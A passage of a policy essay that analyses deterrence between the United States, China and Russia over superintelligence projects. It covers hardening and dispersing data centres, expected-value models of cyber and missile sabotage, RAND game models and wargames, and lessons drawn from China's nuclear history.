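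Protecting an AI project also tends to make it more powerful. Missile submarines of the 1960s were hard to find, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so they made the American second strike safer without adding much to Soviet fears of a first strike. Spare data centres, by contrast, can also be used to build more powerful AI. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, recommends spending at least $500 billion more than currently projected on AI computing by 2030, and $2 billion on cyber and physical defences. The extra computing power would let the country continue its AI work after an attack, but companies already short of chips are unlikely to leave it idle until then, so to China it would look like a larger AI programme.

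The opposite objection is that riding out the transition may be impossible. Countermeasures help if a rival gains its advantages over years, as Mazarr expects. But the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's critique of AGI Rideout, argues that if AI can rapidly improve itself, riding out the transition may only postpone a country's strategic irrelevance. A hardened American data centre would not help the United States if a Chinese system were improving ten times as fast. The United States would still have its nuclear weapons, so resilience depends heavily on whether those weapons would still threaten a country with superintelligence.

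The critique also warns that Beijing might see hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance, even if Washington considered it purely defensive. That is plausible, because a country planning such a bid would want to protect its project from sabotage first. Burying data centres is slow and expensive, so it would be especially noticeable, and a rival might attack before the work was finished.

Supporters of resilience therefore have to decide whether to welcome a Chinese programme that is equally hard to destroy. Schelling's reason for hoping that Soviet submarines would stay hidden suggests that Americans should welcome secure Chinese AI projects. Stokes's recommendation that American officials rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI suggests the opposite. A government that hardens its own projects while preparing to sabotage its rival's is trying to escape mutual vulnerability, and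 its rival will probably recognise this.

### Should governments let hackers in?

Cybersecurity is the hardest kind of protection to give up. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to secure model weights against terrorists and other rogue actors, but many of those precautions would also keep out Chinese or American intelligence services. Securing the weights would therefore make the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose harder to carry out.

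American researchers are already working on defences against states. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a security standard that would begin with today's best practices and eventually protect data centres against sophisticated government hackers. It also recommends research on preventing the theft of model weights and securing the supply of hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres for running trained models, divided into isolated sections, with some connections that carry data in only one direction. The RAND researchers say companies could build these with proven technology.

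In principle, a pact could protect the sites that run finished models and leave those that train new ones exposed. Hospitals and armed forces could then rely on their AI while rivals could still disrupt the next superintelligence project. But an intelligence recursion would involve running a huge number of AI researchers, and much of that is the same kind of work the protected sites would do. A few small protected sites for emergency services would be no cause for alarm, but a large one might be the safest place to run a recursion.

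Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry in *Against racing to AGI* that a rival might turn to missiles if hackers could no longer reach AI projects. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival reached superintelligence and thinks there is an 80 percent chance of this, for an expected loss of 80. A cyberattack has a 50 percent chance of preventing it, with an expected loss of 10 from retaliation. A missile strike has an 80 percent chance of preventing it, with an expected loss of 60 from retaliation. The cyberattack is worth 40 − 10 = 30 and the missile strike is worth 64 − 60 = 4, so the state would choose the cyberattack. If cyberattacks were no longer possible, it would choose the missile strike, which is still worth more than doing nothing.

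If the rival improves its cybersecurity until a cyberattack has a 10 percent chance of working, the attack is worth 8 − 10 = −2, and the missile strike becomes the better choice. If the rival also disperses its chips until a missile strike has a 50 percent chance of working, the strike is worth −20, so the state does nothing.

| What the rival has done | Value of a cyberattack | Value of a missile strike | The state's best choice |
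|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 4 | Cyberattack |
| Improved its cybersecurity | −2 | 4 | Missile strike |
| Dispersed its chips | 30 | −20 | Cyberattack |
| Both | −2 | −20 | No attack |

In this example, the most dangerous programme is one that is safe from hackers but not from missiles. A country that began strengthening all its defences at once might pass through this stage, because installing better software is usually quicker than constructing new buildings. That is a reason to disperse before improving cybersecurity, but no responsible company would leave its weights open to thieves in the meantime. The result also depends on the expected loss from retaliation. If that loss were 70 for a missile strike, as it easily could be between nuclear powers, attacking would not be worthwhile even against a concentrated programme, and better cybersecurity would simply protect the programme.

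Dispersal can also put more civilians at risk. *Gathering Clouds*, a War on the Rocks article by Microsoft's defence and national security policy lead for Asia, who discloses a commercial interest in the idea, recommends spreading data and computing across many places and jurisdictions. An attacker would find it hard to locate any one customer's work in so large a network. The links between its chips would limit how widely a government could disperse a superintelligence project, but whatever it hid this way would be among the work of banks and hospitals. Building data centres in remote places would instead keep the project away from civilians.

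### Checking a promise not to harden

Satellites could monitor a ban on underground data centres fairly easily, but a ban on good cybersecurity would be harder to monitor because a company can screen its staff or disconnect a network without anybody outside noticing. A pact could at most cover construction and air defences, so each side would be unsure whether its hackers could still get in.

Mazarr's proposal has a verification problem of its own, since he wants the United States to be transparent about its intentions while concealing parts of its AI infrastructure. Submarines allowed a similar mix of openness and concealment, because satellites could count them in port even though nobody could find them at sea. Counting AI chips would be less reassuring, because a rival also needs to know what the chips are doing.

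RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a mathematical model of two states racing towards AGI. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. The paper concludes that a state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is holding back. It recommends registers of computing power, inspections of facilities and special hardware that could show compliance without revealing secrets.

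They also find that verification becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheating. Suppose cheating is worth 50, and a rival who discovers it immediately can impose a loss of 5 a month until AGI arrives. With two years left, the cheater would lose 120 and should comply, but with six months left, it would lose only 30 and should cheat. A pact against hardening would have the same weakness, but the ABM Treaty did not, because neither superpower expected the other to gain permanent dominance on a particular date.

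In RAND's video *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen considers seven strategies for superintelligence, including deterrence, and argues that each depends on unresolved assumptions. He worries that committing too early or too late would close off options. A country that leaves its data centres exposed can harden them later, but construction could take longer than an intelligence recursion. Once a country has dispersed and hardened its programme, it can still offer inspections, but it cannot easily make itself vulnerable again to reassure a frightened rival.

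## What happens when one side is more exposed than the other?

If one country dispersed and hardened its AI programme before its rival did, only the rival would still have to fear sabotage. The United States and China are already unequally exposed, because one has far more computing power than the other. Russia has so little advanced AI that a saboteur could hardly hurt it. Delaney notes that the logic of MAIM applies to any pair of rivals, and that China and the United States could swap roles. The outcome might be very different if they did.

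### Who has what to lose

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in a worldwide sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose their machines, so China's true share may be higher. The data also date from March 2025, and both countries have built a great deal since.

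A large stock of chips gives a country more to lose but also more to fall back on. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power, China has 15, and a superintelligence project needs 10. The United States could lose 65 units, or 87 percent of its chips, and still run the project by taking computing power away from all other users. China could lose only 5 units, or a third of its chips, and still do the same. This assumes that the surviving chips are close enough together to work on one model.

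The United States and China also get their chips from different places. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. China makes its own, less advanced chips and supplements them with whatever foreign ones it can get. Delaney says this shortage might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States, so stealing American weights would help it less than it might seem. But American companies depend heavily on factories in Taiwan. A war there could cut off their supply while Chinese factories kept running, at least until their imported machines needed parts. Delaney also says that if fighting over Taiwan had already begun, Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish.

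American projects are probably easier to watch than Chinese ones, because companies announce new models and data centres to customers and investors. A Chinese saboteur may therefore have a better idea of what to attack than an American one, but Chinese leaders may also find it easier to tell when an American project is harmless.

Russia is not exposed in any of these ways. In their TIME op-ed, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that Vladimir Putin had little chance of building superintelligence first but might still threaten sabotage if someone else came close.

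| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 75 percent of Epoch's 2025 sample | About 15 percent of the sample | Very little |
| Advanced chips | Mostly from Taiwan | Domestic chips, plus restricted imports | Imports, despite sanctions |
| How easily rivals can follow its projects | Fairly easily | Less easily | There is little to follow |
| Loss if a rival retaliated against its AI | Very large | Large | Small |

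### A threat that stops only one side

Concentration matters because it affects s, the probability that sabotage works. Suppose each attack has an 84 percent chance of disabling a data centre, independently of the others. If a country has only one site that can train a frontier model, an attacker that attacks it twice will disable it about 97 percent of the time. If the country has four such sites, an attacker that attacks each one once will disable all four only about half the time.

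In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, racing was worthwhile until s passed 0.95. The country with one site would expect to gain only 3, less than the cost, so it would stay out. The country with four sites would expect to gain 50, so it would race. The threat of sabotage therefore deters only the country with one site. If the country with four sites is already ahead, the threat removes its main competitor without preventing its bid for dominance.

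A leader with little to fear from its competitor would have more time to make its AI safe, so it might slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The gap between them matters in the model because the leader can pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

Whether the leading government would take that time depends on how much it feared losing control. If it thought losing control would be as bad as success would be good, it would still race unless it put the chance of losing control at nearly one half. Many people who worry about AI would consider a 20 percent chance intolerable, but such a government would accept it, especially if it expected the laggard to take the same risk.

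### The laggard's choice

A laggard with no realistic chance of winning can still try to stop the leader, and staying out of the race does not make it safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race to AGI in which, unlike in a nuclear standoff, waiting does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because a leader that lost control of its AI would ruin the laggard too.

Suppose the laggard would lose 80 if the leader achieved domination, and the leader has a 0.5 chance of achieving it. The laggard's expected loss is 40. If sabotage cuts the leader's chance to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 8, a reduction of 32. If the laggard expects to lose 30 through retaliation, it should sabotage the leader. If sabotage only cuts the leader's chance to 0.25, the expected loss falls by 20, which is less than the loss from retaliation, so the laggard should hold back.

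The first result depends on a margin of only 2, so slightly better protection for the leader's project would reverse it. But the leader would not know that, because it could only guess how much the laggard feared domination and how much retaliation the laggard expected.

The laggard may also lose patience as the leader nears success, so a leader that has gone years without being attacked might wrongly conclude that its rival will never attack.

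| Leader's chance without sabotage | Leader's chance after sabotage | Cost of domination | Value of sabotage | Expected loss from retaliation | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 | 32 | 30 | Strike |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 30 | Hold back |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 80 | 32 | 30 | Strike |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 15 | Strike |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 30 | Hold back |

The fourth row might describe Russia, which has little AI to lose to retaliation and might strike in circumstances in which China would not.

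But Russia would have to consider China as well. Suppose the United States has a 0.5 chance of achieving dominance and China has a 0.2 chance, and that sabotaging American projects cuts the American chance to 0.1 but raises the Chinese one to 0.4. If Russia fears both equally, sabotage reduces its expected loss from 56 to 40. That reduction of 16 is barely more than the loss of 15 that Russia would incur from the sabotage itself. If Russia thinks Chinese dominance would be only half as bad as American dominance, the reduction is 24. Russia's willingness to attack American data centres could therefore depend on how much it trusts China.

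The last row shows what happens if the laggard fears domination less. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead from AGI could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. If the laggard agrees and puts its loss at only 20, it has no reason to attack. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a laggard that wrongly put its loss at 80 might still strike.

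The leader might be tempted to attack too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could lead states to go to war to secure its advantages for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. A leader that expected sabotage might attack the laggard's hackers or missiles first. This would more closely resemble the original first-strike problem, because the leader would be attacking the laggard's means of attack.

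### Why the leader's promises are hard to believe

The laggard would have no reason to strike if it believed the leader would not use superintelligence against it. The leader might sincerely promise this, and both countries might be better off if the laggard believed it. Political scientists have long studied why such bargains fail.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He says rational governments may still fight because they have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit themselves to keeping a bargain. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the second explanation, arguing that a large and rapid shift in power can make it impossible for the rising state to promise enough to satisfy the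 declining one.

Suppose two states are dividing something, such as influence over a region, that yields 100 a year for four years. If they go to war now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 in the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 to each state on average. If they share the yield equally, each gets 200, so both prefer to share.

Suppose that AI will give one state a 90 percent chance of winning a war next year. The remaining three years will be worth 300 by then, but fighting for them would be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 to the weaker state. The stronger state could then break its promise, offer 20 and keep 280, and the weaker one could do no better by fighting. So the weaker state can count on at most 100 this year and 20 later. Since that total of 120 is less than the 190 it expects from fighting now, it goes to war.

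The problem disappears if the shift is small enough. If the weaker state's chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, fighting next year would be worth 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 to it. The stronger state could offer 80 or more this year, which it could not take back later, and the weaker state would get at least 190 without a war. If superintelligence emerges through many small steps, as Mazarr forecasts, the leader may therefore be able to keep the peace with concessions. If an intelligence recursion instead multiplied the leader's power within months, it might be unable to concede enough in that time to prevent a war.

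The argument also applies to sabotage, perhaps more strongly than to war. A laggard does not need to conquer anybody to prevent the shift. It might lose much less through covert sabotage than through a war, so it might attack over a smaller shift.

Delaney considers whether the United States, as the leader, could bind itself with rules that its AI systems must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a new AI without this safeguard. He thinks Washington might be unwilling to accept such strict limits. China would also need to be sure that the rules were in the models and that they worked, and nobody can yet verify this well enough to stake a country's survival on it.

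Delaney also suggests that the United States might keep its promise out of self-interest. He distinguishes being able to defeat China from being able to do so with negligible losses. If the United States could do only the first, a confrontation might divert resources from its own rapid growth, end profitable trade and, if some Chinese warheads survived, endanger American cities. But the prospect of these losses would reassure China only while they remained large, and the technology might keep reducing them.

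The leader could instead make the shift smaller. Mueller's strategies for averting attacks on AGI projects include rewards for not attacking, such as agreements to share technology. If the laggard received the leader's technology, its chance of winning a war might fall to 40 percent instead of 10. Theft could have the same effect. Delaney notes that if China could steal American weights well into an intelligence recursion, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have less reason to attack. A leader that secured its weights would protect its lead but remove that reassurance.

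Uneven information makes a bargain harder still. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that researchers measure its capabilities badly. Two governments might therefore disagree about which is stronger, and one might even enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is a poor fit for AI because its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into each state's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military AI look different from civilian AI. Those standards could help a lagging state see that a particular system was not a weapon, but they would not stop a general-purpose system from being turned into one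 the next year.

The contributors disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more or less dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, because governments may misjudge one another, and argues that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Powell's argument also counts against speed if the race leaves one country far ahead. It is a weaker objection to Kreps's view if two countries reach AGI at nearly the same time, since the shift in power between them would then be small.

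### RAND's game models

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, presents a series of game-theory models of the race between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Root finds that mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage if the game is played only once.

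As an invented example, suppose each country's AI is worth 3 if nobody interferes with it, and that when one country sabotages the other's AI, the victim loses 2 and the saboteur gains 1.

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 each | US 1, China 4 |
| United States sabotages | US 4, China 1 | 2 each |

The United States and China each gain 1 by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is not quite the outcome MAIM's defenders want, because the countries actually sabotage each other. In a game played once with simultaneous moves, neither side can respond to what the other does, so threats cannot deter either of them.

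A state that is less exposed to sabotage may prefer mutual sabotage to mutual restraint. Suppose the American programme is so well dispersed that Chinese sabotage reduces its payoff by only 0.5 and gives China an advantage of only 0.25. If both sides sabotage, the United States gets 3.5 and China gets 1.25, whereas mutual restraint would give each of them 3. China would gain 1.75 from an agreement, but to get one it would have to offer Washington something worth more than 0.5, such as a trade concession, as well as stopping its own sabotage. The United States therefore has little reason to negotiate, although MAIM's defenders hope that the threat of sabotage will push states to do so.

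Root then makes the model more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. It may not help here, possibly because players don't fear later punishment if the next round might bring a decisive weapon.

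In his final version, he adds the growing risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intended, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose, in the unequal example, that mutual sabotage drove both projects into hiding and the added danger reduced each country's payoff by 1. The United States would then get 2.5 from mutual sabotage and would prefer restraint. The less exposed country might therefore negotiate because it feared AI, even if it did not fear its rival's hackers.

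According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their view, each state would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so, because racing makes war and loss of control much more likely. The paper says that Abraham, Kavner and Moon combine the two views in one model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Better information about the rival might be enough to end the race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma a state would sabotage its rival even if it were certain the rival would hold back.

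None of these models can show which game Washington and Beijing are playing. That depends on how each government values being first, and the modellers have to assume those values.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has also asked people to act out AI crises in a series of games called "Infinite Potential." Rich Girven said that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had played 52 games based on nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each game lasts two hours, with about 13 players on average. Participants act as senior officials who meet under a simulated national security adviser and recommend a course of action to the president.

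In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. The players first had to respond to the possibility that China might soon overtake them, and then to a claim that their own side had already won.

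The players' beliefs about the advantage of being first strongly affected what they recommended. Those who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

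This fits the laggard's choice, in which the decision to strike depends on how bad it would be to be dominated. It also suggests that officials in the same government would disagree about how bad that would be. The players had to decide whether to believe China's 12-month timetable and the American company's claim, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave a durable advantage. In a real crisis, an adviser who was sure it did might persuade the others before anyone had checked.

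The exercise is weaker evidence about sabotage because the summary of the six runs does not report how often players recommended it. Abecassis, by contrast, said sabotage was common in the two exercises he described. Six runs are also too few to estimate how likely any decision would be, and Girven says the aim of the series is "not prediction but preparedness." RAND did not assign beliefs to players at random, so those who believed in a first-mover advantage may already have been more hawkish.

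The RAND exercise's biggest limitation on the question of unequal exposure is that every player was advising an American president, and RAND wrote China's moves in advance. Players could argue about how Beijing would respond to an American lead, but nobody had to decide as China, with its smaller stock of chips and its fear of being dominated.

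## What does the unequal US–China nuclear balance show?

China has been the more vulnerable side in a nuclear rivalry since it tested its first bomb in October 1964. For about thirty years, either superpower might have been able to destroy China's whole arsenal in a first strike, yet neither attacked. The Chinese case shows how a weaker state can live with vulnerability and how a stronger one responds when the vulnerability becomes mutual.

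### Three decades with a few missiles

Ten years after its first nuclear test, China probably had about 75 warheads and some tens of bombs. By 1985 it may have had 151 warheads, roughly half as many as Britain or France, while the American and Soviet arsenals were each more than fifty times larger. These estimates come from Fravel and Medeiros's 2010 article *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, which tries to explain why Chinese leaders tolerated such a weak position for so long.

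The weapons were also easy to destroy. China's first missile able to reach Washington or Moscow, the DF-5, entered service only in the early 1980s. China reportedly had only four by the early 1990s and twenty a few years later. They stood in fixed silos, and crews had to fuel them before launch, which was slow and dangerous. Most of the shorter-range missiles sat in caves, and crews had to roll them out, raise them and fuel them. China's only missile submarine made no deterrent patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s, and the country had no system to warn of incoming missiles.

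Fravel and Medeiros offer two explanations. The first is that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attacks and resisting nuclear threats, so they saw no need for many. Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that having a few was "just fine". In 1983 Deng told Canada's prime minister that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, they would "also suffer some retaliation". Under this idea, which Fravel and Medeiros call assured retaliation, a country can deter a first strike if a small number of its weapons would survive and do unacceptable damage in reply. Neither leader seems to have worked out how many weapons had to survive or how much damage was unacceptable, the questions that occupied McNamara's Pentagon.

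The second explanation is that the army could not have planned for anything more ambitious. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 left it short of expertise, secrecy kept officials from discussing nuclear policy, and nobody would contradict Mao. As China grew richer, restraint that came mainly from these obstacles was likely to fade, while restraint that came mainly from the leaders' beliefs could have lasted.

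China's nuclear strategy changed little. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) found that Chinese military textbooks described only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack. China stored its warheads separately from its missiles and kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But it allowed some ambiguity about whether the promise would hold if the United States attacked Chinese nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

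That ambiguity could matter for AI. If China ran part of its nuclear command system in the same data centres as an advanced AI project, an American missile aimed at the project might look like an attack on China's nuclear forces. The Chinese strategists whom Cunningham and Fravel studied were fairly relaxed about escalation because they thought no dispute with the United States would be important enough for either side to risk nuclear war. A dispute over a bid for superintelligence might be important enough for them to take that risk.

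### How many missiles would have survived?

Wu Riqiang, a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange for *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) and used it to assess China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that retaliation had been, and remained, "far from assured". Since China had relied on its nuclear force anyway, he inferred that it had a very low standard for effective deterrence.

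A force can fall far short of assured retaliation and still frighten an attacker, as a simple calculation shows. It assumes, as in the earlier example of missiles in silos, that each warhead independently has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. These are not Wu's figures. The table compares a force of 20 missiles, about the number of DF-5s in the late 1990s, with one of 100.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Chance that at least one of 20 missiles survives | Chance that at least one of 100 missiles survives |
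|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 98% |
| 3 | 15% | 55% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% |

An American attack with 80 warheads would therefore have had a 97 percent chance of destroying all 20 missiles. Suppose, as before, that a government would gain 100 from an attack and lose 10,000 from retaliation. A 3 percent chance of retaliation means an expected loss of 300, so the government should not attack.

With five warheads per silo, the chance that any missile survives falls to about 0.6 percent and the expected loss is only 64, so the attack looks worthwhile. But the attacker would have to trust its arithmetic and intelligence completely. If it thought there was even a 2 percent chance that it had overlooked a missile in a cave, the expected loss would be at least 200. China encouraged such doubts by using decoys and keeping the size and location of its forces ambiguous.

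Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls this "first strike uncertainty" and says that it has to be high enough to deter. His main example is 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear facilities after fighting on their border. He takes the threat as evidence that the uncertainty was still too low. In his account, the superpowers did not begin to believe that China could retaliate until after it deployed the DF-3, a missile that could reach Soviet territory, in the mid-1970s. Wu adds that Chinese leaders themselves did not feel confident until the mid-1980s.

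The 1969 crisis also resembles MAIM, because a stronger state threatened a rival's weapons programme before it matured. The threat probably helped persuade China to negotiate that autumn, which is the effect MAIM's defenders hope for. But the talks concerned the border, and China went on building weapons. The United States had also considered attacking the Chinese programme, but Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against it in September 1964, a month before China's first test.

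It is hard to say how much China's few missiles contributed to the peace. The superpowers may have had little wish to attack China anyway, and a small deterrent is enough against an enemy that is hardly tempted to attack. The years before the mid-1970s are hard to explain if the missiles were the main reason for the peace.

### Why a few surviving data centres would not deter

Doubt about whether an attack will succeed deters a saboteur much less than it deters a nuclear attacker, because a data centre that survives sabotage can only go on training or running AI, while a missile that survives a first strike can destroy a city.

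If a state would lose 100 from its rival reaching superintelligence and puts the chance of that at 80 percent, sabotage that was certain to work would be worth 80 to it, before any loss from retaliation. A 3 percent chance of failure lowers this to 77.6. The same chance of failure gave the nuclear attacker an expected loss of 300, three times what it hoped to gain. One hidden missile might have been enough for China to deter a nuclear attack, but one hidden data centre would not be enough to deter sabotage. A government could deter sabotage by making it much more likely to fail.

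A hidden data centre might deter sabotage if it held a finished AI system that could hack the saboteur in return. Otherwise it might provoke an attack, because secrecy can make rivals overestimate the danger.

China's small nuclear arsenal may protect its data centres as well as its cities, since an American president considering a strike on a Chinese AI project would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation. To that extent, the lesson about uncertainty applies to AI deterrence, but it applies through the nuclear arsenal, and a covert cyberattack is much less likely than a missile strike to provoke nuclear retaliation.

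### Should the United States accept its own vulnerability?

McNamara gave up on damage limitation against the Soviet Union, but it remained plausible against China for decades because the United States might destroy most Chinese missiles on the ground and intercept the rest. If only four warheads survived, the United States could fire eleven of its 44 interceptors at each and, in theory, would almost certainly stop all four.

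American officials have therefore avoided saying whether the United States and China are mutually vulnerable. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who reacted with distrust, thinking something must be badly wrong if Washington could not answer "so simple a question". Glaser and Fetter argue that the United States should stop trying to preserve its ability to limit damage from a Chinese attack, because that ability would do little to help it protect its allies, while putting pressure on both sides to escalate in a crisis and convincing Beijing that American intentions were hostile.

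Brendan Green, Austin Long and Matthew Kroenig disagreed with them in the same journal the following year. Kroenig's argument for nuclear superiority and Long and Green's research on tracking Soviet submarines are both reasons not to give up the effort. Another argument is that if Washington announced that it could not escape Chinese retaliation, Japan might doubt that an American president would risk an attack on Los Angeles to defend Tokyo, and Beijing might feel freer to use conventional force.

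Glaser and Fetter's position looks stronger as China's arsenal grows, because the damage-limitation ability they want the United States to give up is shrinking anyway. The objection about allies is more serious, but it concerns what the government should say. A government could stop building weapons for damage limitation without announcing that it was vulnerable.

Washington does not seem to be doing either. Talmadge wrote in *China and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that it had long resisted acknowledging mutual vulnerability with China. Trump's plan for a missile shield that could stop attacks by major powers moves it further from accepting that vulnerability. On 19 November 2026, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, while Reagan was pursuing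 a missile shield of his own, so the declaration need not be an admission that no one can escape retaliation, even though it sounds like one.

The American record is discouraging for MAIM. For decades, Washington has refused even to acknowledge a nuclear vulnerability that it probably cannot escape. Hendrycks and his co-authors want it to agree to leave its data centres unhardened, a vulnerability it could reduce at any time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks after the summit also suggest a preference for superiority. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

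MAIM's defenders could reply that a country can be vulnerable without admitting it. American presidents have treated China as able to destroy American cities, whatever their officials said publicly. But China's missiles are visible enough for a president to take them seriously. Its ability to sabotage an American training run is secret and perhaps untested, so a president who disliked being vulnerable could dismiss it more easily.

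### China's build-up

In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads. In a December 2025 report, it put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. This growth has been faster than some outside forecasts. In 2022, for example, CNAS started from 350 warheads in 2021 and projected between 620 and 1,250 by 2030, but the Pentagon's figures put China near the bottom of that range by 2024.

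In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 320 new missile silos in three large fields in northern and western China. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. It also thinks China is preparing to be able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. The United States still has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile, so the balance remains very unequal.

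Few people who relied on China's past restraint expected its arsenal to grow this much. In 2015, Cunningham and Fravel predicted only a modest expansion in the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had predicted in 2006 that improving American forces would push China towards a larger arsenal, and Long and Green wrote in 2015 that a rising China would not accept decisive inferiority for ever. These predictions were closer on the size of the arsenal. But Cunningham and Fravel also expected China to add missiles and warheads that could reach the continental United States, to make retaliation more certain, and China has not renounced its promise of no first use.

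Observers explain China's build-up in at least three ways. One is that China wants its nuclear force to be able to survive an attack. American warheads, sensors and interceptors have all improved, so a force that was adequate in 1990 might not be adequate now. The silo fields fit this explanation because an attacker that cannot tell which silos are loaded has to attack all of them, even though each fixed silo is an easy target. Attacking 320 silos with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, or about 41 percent of the 1,550 long-range warheads that the United States could deploy under the New START treaty. If only 100 silos held missiles and the attacker knew which ones, it would need just 200 warheads.

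A second explanation is that China wants more than survival. With a large arsenal, it might expect the United States to stay out of a war over Taiwan, or it might be able to answer a limited American nuclear attack with a limited one of its own. A third is that Xi may think a great power should have a great power's arsenal, and the obstacles that held back the army under Mao have gone.

A stockpile of 1,000 warheads seems to be more than first strike uncertainty requires, which counts against the view that China is only trying to survive. But Chinese planners may be preparing for an American missile shield that does not exist yet. Wu said in a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that China was rich and advanced enough that the United States was very unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. This makes it harder to explain the whole expansion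 as a desperate response to American pressure. The motives probably overlap, and the silos do not show which came first.

Whatever its motives, China has been spending to make its nuclear forces less vulnerable, and it is likely to do the same with its AI programme. American export limits are one source of vulnerability, and Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy under licence, as it tries to develop its own. But China may be much less patient with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Mao and Deng could tolerate a tiny arsenal because they thought a few bombs were enough to deter, whereas nobody thinks a few data centres are. Building spare data centres would also look more threatening to Americans than building new silos does, because the data centres would add to China's AI power.

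American officials could watch China build hundreds of missile silos in the open desert for years, and the United States did not bomb them. This is some evidence against the fear that a country hardening its AI programme would be attacked before it finished. The evidence is limited because China could already retaliate with the missiles it had, and because the silos posed a kind of threat that Americans had lived with since the Soviet build-up.

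### The AI dialogue of 2026

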